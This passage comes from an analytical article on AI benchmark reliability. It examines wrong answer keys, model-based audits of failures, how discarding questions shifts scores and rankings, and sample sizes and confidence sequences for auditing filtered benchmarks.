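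The benchmark's main measure is stricter than single-try accuracy because it requires a model to answer all four prompts in a family correctly on four tries each. GPT-6.2 Astra does this for 92.4% of families. Nobody has measured people in the same way. A person with an independent 90.8% chance of answering each prompt correctly would get all four right on one try each only 68% of the time. Perfect consistency is reasonable to want from software, but the human trial did not show that people can meet that standard.

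### A second model reviews the failures

Google tested 18 models six times on each prompt, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, and recorded about 5,550 wrong answers. The launch paper also reports a check of these failures by Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Anthropic. For each of the 1,492 prompt-model pairs with at least one wrong answer, Claude read one wrong answer together with the image and the answer key. It judged 3% of these answers potentially correct or defensible, with each pair weighted by its number of wrong answers.

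Few of the answer keys appear to be wrong, judging also by the models' scores. GPT-6.2 Sol matched the key at least once in six tries on all but about eight of the 544 prompts, so at most about 1.5% of the keys are ones a strong model cannot match.

Even so, a few wrong answer keys could matter for the best models. Three per cent of the wrong answers is about 170. A prompt with a wrong key that all 18 models fail on every try would add 108 wrong answers, so two such prompts would more than account for the 3%. They would also account for 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 73 wrong answers, or 16%.

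The review has several weaknesses as an audit. Claude saw the answer key, which may have made it more willing to accept the key's answers. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and Claude is itself unreliable there, meeting the four-tries standard on only 62% of the vision families. When it misreads an image, it cannot reliably tell whether the key is right. People spot-checked its verdicts but did not validate them systematically. Gemini 4 Carbon assigned the same cause as Claude to 84% of the failures, but both models could be making the same mistake.

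Using another company's model helps less than it might seem. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the model it checked than an auditor from the same family did. Claude was also one of the 18 models under test. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) reports that newer judge models prefer their own output more strongly than older ones did. That preference probably had little effect here, because only about 3% of the answers Claude reviewed were its own.

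The review also skipped the 159 prompts on which no model's answer was marked wrong, so it could not find wrong answer keys that all the models matched. Such keys may have been more likely to remain in the benchmark than keys that models contradicted, because the builders had used model outputs in their own audit.

*From Small to Large* (2026) used a better design for medical text questions. Its auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, saw the answer key but not the models' answers, and had to choose its own answer before judging the key. The audit mixed 107 questions that all twelve models had missed with 445 that divided the leading models and 60 that every model had solved. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, then examined each objection. Objections remained after this review for 65 of the 107 questions that all the models had missed and none of the 60 that all had solved.

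Comparing the answers marked wrong with one another can also help find errors in the answer key. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave twelve models 5,406 questions from MMLU, a text-only exam. On 69 questions, all twelve gave the same answer and contradicted the key. The key was wrong in all 63 cases that the researchers could resolve. But this method found only 34 of 85 errors that experts had already documented.

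For Humanity's First Exam, human reviewers could start with the roughly 11 prompts that GPT-6.2 Astra failed on all six tries. People in the trial typically needed about a minute per seed, so several new reviewers could quickly answer these prompts without seeing the answer key. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google is offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that still defeat leading models, and new material will need the same review.

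### HumanSightBench: every question, three people

Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested every question in *HumanSightBench* on people. The benchmark, from ByteDance and several Chinese universities, has 2,876 short-answer questions about images. One group of annotators wrote the questions, then three ordinary adults answered each one independently, without seeing any model's output. They had 60 seconds and could zoom in on the original image. A question passed only if all three gave the verified answer and nobody objected to it.

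If the three disagreed, the team looked for the cause. It rewrote questions with ambiguous wording, several plausible answers or unclear visual evidence, and discarded those that failed again. If the cause was one person's mistake, the question could stay after another independent review. The team also dropped questions whose visual evidence was too small or degraded to see, which should exclude unreadable images like those that may affect MME-RealWorld.

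Requiring all three people to answer correctly filters out more ambiguous questions than Google's rule, which requires at least three out of four. If a question has two equally good answers and each person picks the accepted one half the time, it passes 12.5% of the time under the first rule and 31% of the time under Google's.

Su and colleagues used models only after the human checks, to remove questions that had become too easy for them. They stress that model failure therefore plays no part in deciding whether people can solve a question. But the same questions survive both filters in either order, so a question with a wrong answer key that gets past the reviewers is still more likely than a sound one to survive the model screen. The paper does not name the screening models or report how many questions they removed, so nobody can estimate how large this effect is.

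It also gives no overall human score, and one based on the reviewers' answers would be close to 100% by construction. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the questions in at least one of three tries, but only 27.5% of the counting questions. The same model scores 96.8% on a single try on Humanity's First Exam, which includes text tasks and accepted prompts that one model had failed once.

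Two published examples show why the hardest questions need another check. One asks how many rings match the colour of a marked ring, and the answer key is 106. The protocol excludes questions that need extensive counting, but unless the rings form neat rows, three people would each have had to count nearly two rings a second without a mistake. The other example asks for the text in a speech bubble. The key is "cirto", but four models all read "grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three tries. In the MMLU results, such agreement nearly always meant the key was wrong. Here the models may instead share a tendency to read the expected word, as Su and colleagues believe. A person could check the answer in seconds by looking at the bubble.

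In an earlier round of tests, all eight models failed 461 questions (16%) on every try, including 62% of the counting questions. Su and colleagues treat these shared failures as stronger evidence of a common weakness in the models. But questions with wrong answer keys would also fall into this group, so new reviewers should answer all 461 without seeing the keys before anyone draws that conclusion.

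## What discarding questions does to reported scores

Kelly and colleagues filtered Humanity's First Exam before release, so it has no earlier scores to compare with. Filtering a published benchmark changes scores that people already cite. Readers also tend to treat the share of removed questions as a measure of how flawed the old benchmark was, but that share can greatly overstate or understate the flaws.

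### Discard rate and error rate

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) built the MMStar benchmark by pooling 22,401 questions from six older benchmarks and keeping 1,500, a discard rate of 93%. The main aim was to keep questions that need the image. Eight language models answered every question from the text alone, and dropping those that more than two models got right left 11,607. The paper then used 16 VLMs to sort the rest by difficulty, and the final 1,500 were picked by hand for balance across six skills. Most of the discarded questions may have had correct answer keys.

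The text-only step removed 48% of the pool, but lucky guesses may inflate this figure, as they may in DatBench's blind filter. If eight models guess independently on a four-option question, three or more of them are right 32% of the time. Still, models can answer many questions without the image. On 57% of the questions in ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, at least six of the eight models were right, which guessing would achieve on only 0.4%.

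Rearranging the earlier formula for the discard rate gives the noise:

noise = discard rate × precision ÷ recall

Multiplying by precision takes out the sound questions that the filter removed by mistake. Dividing by recall adds the faulty ones it missed.

DatBench's quality filter removed 3.04% of its pool. DatologyAI measured neither precision nor recall, so an estimate has to borrow them. Guo measured a precision of 86% for two judge models on screened ImageNet images, while the scores on MMMU-Pro suggest about 50% at best for DatologyAI's judge on that dataset. Suppose that the judge catches 90% of the faulty questions it sees. The failure screen must pass them on first, and screens like it caught 21% of the wrong labels in ImageNet and 46% of the disputed answers in VQA v2. The two extremes are then

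low: 3.04% × 0.50 / (0.46 × 0.90) = 3.7%

high: 3.04% × 0.86 / (0.21 × 0.90) = 13.8%

A filter that removed 3% of the questions is thus compatible with noise of anywhere from about 4% to 14%.

For the spatial questions, the discard rate probably overstates the noise. Circular evaluation sent nearly every faulty question to the judge, so the filter's recall should be close to the judge's 90%. With the same two values for precision, the 42% discard rate corresponds to noise of 23% to 40%.

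The counts also show that accuracy figures from one study don't always apply to another. Guo's judges caught only 68% of the wrong labels on screened images. If DatologyAI's judge had caught the same share on the spatial questions, with a precision of 86%, it would have approved about 1,440 faulty questions, which is more than the 593 questions it approved in total.

### Why the ranking cannot change

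Suppose a benchmark has N questions and a model answers a share s of them correctly. A filter then removes a share d of the questions, all of which every model had failed. The model keeps its sN correct answers, now out of (1 − d)N questions, so its new score is

s′ = sN / ((1 − d)N) = s / (1 − d)

If the filter removes 20% of the questions, and every model got those questions wrong, a score of 40% becomes 50% and a score of 30% becomes 37.5%. The gap between them widens from 10 points to 12.5, but the models' ranking stays the same because every score grows by the same factor.

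This is true whether the removed questions were faulty or sound. If DatologyAI had replaced its judge with a coin toss, the ranking after this step would have been just as stable. The evidence that one model beats another comes from the questions that only one of them gets right. The filter removes none of those, so the wider gap doesn't make that evidence any stronger.

*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* treats the consistency of model clusters before and after cleaning as confirmation that DatologyAI's method captures rankings accurately. For the quality filter, arithmetic guarantees that consistency. The paper's discussion of how to choose a subset of questions is more careful. It calls rank correlation a "low-bar" metric because even random subsets do well on it.

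A stable ranking also doesn't show that noise was harmless, because a filter that removes only the questions every model fails keeps the wrong answer keys that some models match, and those are the ones that distort rankings. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions have wrong answer keys. Model A answers 700 of the 900 valid questions correctly and also matches 30 of the wrong keys. Model B answers 720 valid questions correctly and matches no wrong keys. A leads by 73% to 72%. If neither model matches 60 of the wrong keys and the filter removes only those 60 questions, A still leads, by 77.7% to 76.6%. On the valid questions alone, B leads by 80.0% to 77.8%.

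### Testing the formula on DatBench's spatial scores

GLM-4.1V-9B-Base, the best of the 27 models on the spatial questions, scored 25.9% before cleaning. The formula gives a predicted score of 25.9/(1 − 0.4207) = 44.7% after cleaning, but DatologyAI reports 36.8%.

The main reason is probably that DatologyAI also removed 1,606 blind-solvable spatial questions, and models with the image do well on those. If b is the share of blind-solvable questions, t is the model's accuracy on them, and the two filters remove different questions, then

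s′ = (s − bt) / (1 − d − b)

GLM-4.1V-9B-Base originally answered about 2,192 of the 8,462 questions correctly. After both filters, 3,296 questions remain, and it answered 36.8% of them correctly, or about 1,213. The other 979 correct answers must have been among the 1,606 blind-solvable questions, so t, the share of those questions it answered correctly, is about 61%. That is plausible for questions that at least one small model can answer without the image.

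The same calculation for other models explains why some of them changed places:

| Model | Original score | Predicted from the quality filter alone | Reported after cleaning | Implied accuracy on blind-solvable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Base | 25.9% | 44.7% | 36.8% | 61% |
| InternVL3-9B | 22.6% | 39.0% | 32.9% | 52% |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 15.5% | 26.8% | 15.1% | 51% |
| InternVL2-8B | 14.6% | 25.2% | 19.4% | 37% |
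| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13.2% | 22.8% | 19.7% | 29% |

InternVL2.5-2B scored 0.9 points higher than InternVL2-8B before questions were discarded and 4.3 points lower afterward. Questions answerable without the image had supplied more than 60% of InternVL2.5-2B's correct answers, so removing them lowered its score the most. The quality filter could not have caused this reversal.

The formula could also fail if the original scores came from a single pass and the failure screen used circular evaluation, because some of the removed questions would then have earned credit originally. That is unlikely, since the low original scores suggest that they also came from circular evaluation. A new run with random sampling could also change which questions a model gets right.

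The text-only runs probably used circular evaluation too. DatologyAI dropped a driving or monitoring question if even one model answered it correctly without the image. Under ordinary scoring, 27 models guessing independently would together have answered 99.8% of five-option questions correctly, but the filter removed only 19% of the spatial set.

If the judge removed hard but valid questions, even a score that matched the prediction would be too high. If the filter's precision is P and we ignore faulty questions that stayed in, the model's accuracy on all valid questions is s/(1 − dP). For GLM-4.1V-9B-Base, this is 32.8% at a precision of 50% and 40.6% at 86%.

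The quality filter also changed the mix of questions. Questions about RealWorldQA's everyday photographs made up 9% of the spatial questions before filtering and 15% after. The two scores therefore come from somewhat different tests, regardless of any errors in the answer keys.

### Correcting keys can reorder models

Correcting the answer key changes a model's score by the share of questions on which it gains credit minus the share on which it loses credit. Both shares depend on the model, so corrections can change how models rank. Deleting ambiguous questions can also change the ranking if some models had matched the key on those questions and others had not.

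POPE is the extreme case. Calculated from the full tables that Neuhaus and Hein published, the rank correlation between the old and new order of the 17 models is 0.005, so the old ranking is practically useless for predicting the new one. Only 4.4 points had separated first place from last in the old ranking.

Model rankings on ImageNet are more stable. Among the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.92, and the top two and bottom three kept their places. In the middle, SigLIP2-g went from 0.3 points behind EffNetV2 to 0.8 points ahead, perhaps partly because the new scoring accepts several labels per image.

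Correcting the answer keys can also widen one method's lead over another. On POPE's adversarial questions, *SpecLook* leads a rival method, SpecEyes, by 1.3 points with the original keys and by 1.6 or 1.8 points with the corrected ones, depending on which larger model the two methods use.

| Case | Method | Share affected | Change in scores | Change in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | Text-only screen, then selection by hand | 93% removed | GPT-4V: 66.0% on average on the six sources, 57.1% on MMStar | GPT-4V rises from third or lower to first |
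| DatBench, spatial (mostly MME-RealWorld) | Failure screen and judge, plus a blind filter | 42% removed by the judge, 19% by the blind filter | GLM-4.1V-9B-Base: +10.9 points | Some swaps, probably due to the blind filter |
| POPE | Two people relabel | 5.5% of keys wrong, 9% ambiguous | −0.6 to +5.5 points (F1) | First falls to tenth, twelfth rises to second |
| TextVQA | Judge accepts equivalent wording | 21–32% of recorded errors | +3.4 to +6.1 points | One adjacent swap among four models |
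| ImageNet | Trained annotators relabel | About 12% of labels wrong | +0.05 to +6.1 points | Changes in the middle only |
| ImageNet-Hard, ImageNet half | Strict scoring on new labels | 32% without a correct accepted answer | Best model: +1.0 point | Top ten move by at most two places |
| JAMMEval | People rewrite or remove | 17% removed, many more rewritten | +0.8 to +43.4 points | Rank correlations of 0.77 to 1.00 |
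| Humanity's First Exam | Human trial and audit before release | 57% of question families removed | No earlier scores | No earlier ranking |

The shares in the table measure different things, so they cannot rank the benchmarks by quality. The MMStar row needs particular care because the 57.1% comes from a high-resolution version of GPT-4V and the new benchmark has a different mix of subjects. But the size of the affected share is a poor guide to how much a ranking will change. Relabelling under 15% of POPE's questions reshuffled the ranking, while using a failure screen and a judge to remove 42% of the spatial questions left the order unchanged.

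### What smaller benchmarks cost in precision

A score on a limited set of questions is an estimate of how the model would do on similar questions. Its standard error is

√(s(1 − s)/N)

For a fixed score, the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. Removing 42% of 8,462 questions leaves 4,902, which multiplies the standard error by √(8,462/4,902) = 1.31. Removing the blind-solvable questions as well raises the factor to 1.6. The 95% margin for GLM-4.1V-9B-Base grows from ±0.9 points to ±1.6, which is tolerable.

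A score of 57.1% on MMStar's 1,500 questions has a margin of error of ±2.5 points, compared with ±0.6 on the full pool of 22,401. These margins assume that the questions are independent.

### How many questions to check by hand

People can measure a filter's precision by checking a random sample of the questions it removed. If a share p of k checked questions is truly faulty, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/k)

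With 200 checks and a precision of 85%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/200), or about ±5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks, so ±2.5 points would need nearly 800. Fewer checks are enough when the filter removed only a few hundred questions, because the sample then covers much of what was removed. For the 420 questions removed from MMMU-Pro, 200 checks at the same precision would give about ±3.6 points.

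Checking only the removed questions leaves recall unknown. It is easier to estimate the noise directly from two samples, one of removed questions and one of kept questions. If m is the share of kept questions that are faulty, then

noise = dP + (1 − d)m

Suppose a filter removes 10% of a benchmark. Reviewers check 200 of the removed questions and 200 of the kept ones, and find 170 faulty in the first group and 6 in the second. The estimated share of faulty questions in the original benchmark is then 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 11.2%, with a margin of about ±2.2 points. The filter's recall, the share of faulty questions it removed, is 8.5/11.2 = 76%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the kept questions, because there are nine times as many. A benchmark builder with a budget for 400 checks should therefore use most of them on kept questions.

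To compare two models' accuracy, reviewers need to check only the questions that the models answer differently. When both models give the same answer, correcting the answer key changes both scores equally, so the gap between them stays the same. This shortcut doesn't work for F1, the score that POPE uses.

### Auditing with confidence sequences

The ±5-point margin assumes that the reviewers decided on 200 checks in advance. In practice, people watch the result as it comes in and may stop once it looks precise or favourable enough. Each look is another opportunity to stop on a random fluctuation, so the interval contains the true value less often than the stated 95%.

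A confidence sequence solves this problem by giving a new interval after every check. With the stated probability, all of the intervals contain the true value, so the auditor can stop at any time. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) developed a version for checking labels. They wanted to audit wildlife records that determine payments to landowners in Kenya, but also tested it on relabelled ImageNet images.

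The method divides the items into groups, for example by label. Before each check, it uses the earlier results to predict the error rate e of each group. It then picks a group at random, mostly in proportion to M√(e(1 − e)), where M is the number of unchecked items in the group. Large groups with uncertain labels get the most attention, but every group keeps some chance. An expert checks a random item from the chosen group, and the method calculates

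Z = θ + (M/(Nπ)) × (v − e)

Here θ is the overall error rate predicted before the check, N is the number of items, π is the probability of picking that group, and v is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Dividing by π compensates for checking some groups more often than others, so Z equals the true error rate on average, even if the predictions are poor.

The intervals come from a betting method. For each possible error rate m, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the true rate is higher than m, while a second gambler, also starting with 1 unit, bets that it is lower. After each check, the first gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + λ(Z − m), where λ is the size of the bet. If m is the true rate, the bets are fair, and each gambler has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40 units. The method rules out m once either gambler reaches 40 units, and the remaining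 values form the 95% interval.

On the relabelled ImageNet data, the method needed a median of 1,394 checks to establish the error rate to within 2 points at 95.5% confidence. It needed 1,539 when it picked items at random, and an older confidence sequence needed 2,216. An ordinary fixed-size sample needs 748, so being able to stop at any time nearly doubled the number of checks. On CIFAR-10N, a set of tiny images labelled by crowd workers, the method needed 790 checks, compared with 1,434 for a fixed-size sample. Lin and colleagues note that choosing groups this way reduces the number of checks most when uncertainty differs a lot between groups.

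After filtering, a benchmark audit can naturally divide the questions into those the judge removed, those it approved, and those it never saw. In the example with a 10% discard rate, the rule would assign about four fifths of the checks to the kept questions.

No sampling method can determine what counts as an error. Lin and colleagues treat the expert's verdict as the truth. Guo counts 11.1% of ImageNet's labels as wrong under one relabelling and 15.7% under the other. A margin of ±2 points around either figure would exclude the other.

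### What a report should state

Anyone who publishes a score on a filtered benchmark should name the exact version of both the benchmark and the model. Google used Gemini 3.5 Flash to select variants for Humanity's First Exam, but by the time of the final tests it had retired the model and was redirecting requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so any scores reported for the older model would have come from the newer one. Kelly and colleagues disclose this and leave the older model out of their results.

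The report should also list how many questions each step removed and why. Kelly and colleagues give a clear count for each step, but not for each kind of fault their audit found. DatologyAI counts each of the judge's overlapping verdicts, but a count for each combination of verdicts would be more useful. The list should also include any topics that filtering removed entirely, such as three of the 23 categories in Humanity's First Exam.

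Researchers who discard questions should report scores on both the original and the cleaned sets, using the same saved model answers and the same scoring rule. Reporting a score after each filtering step would be even better, because the quality filter and the blind filter moved DatBench's spatial scores in opposite directions. Guo also recommends publishing corrected answer sets, which would let others rescore their own models.

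A benchmark's report should state the filter's precision and the share of faulty questions among those it kept, with the number of checks behind each figure. Builders who use a failure screen can follow Guo's suggestion to run it on images that people have already relabelled and report how many of the images it keeps have wrong labels. The noise in DatBench's spatial questions is estimated at 23% to 40%. Checking two hundred removed questions and two hundred kept ones would narrow that estimate to within about three or four points either way.
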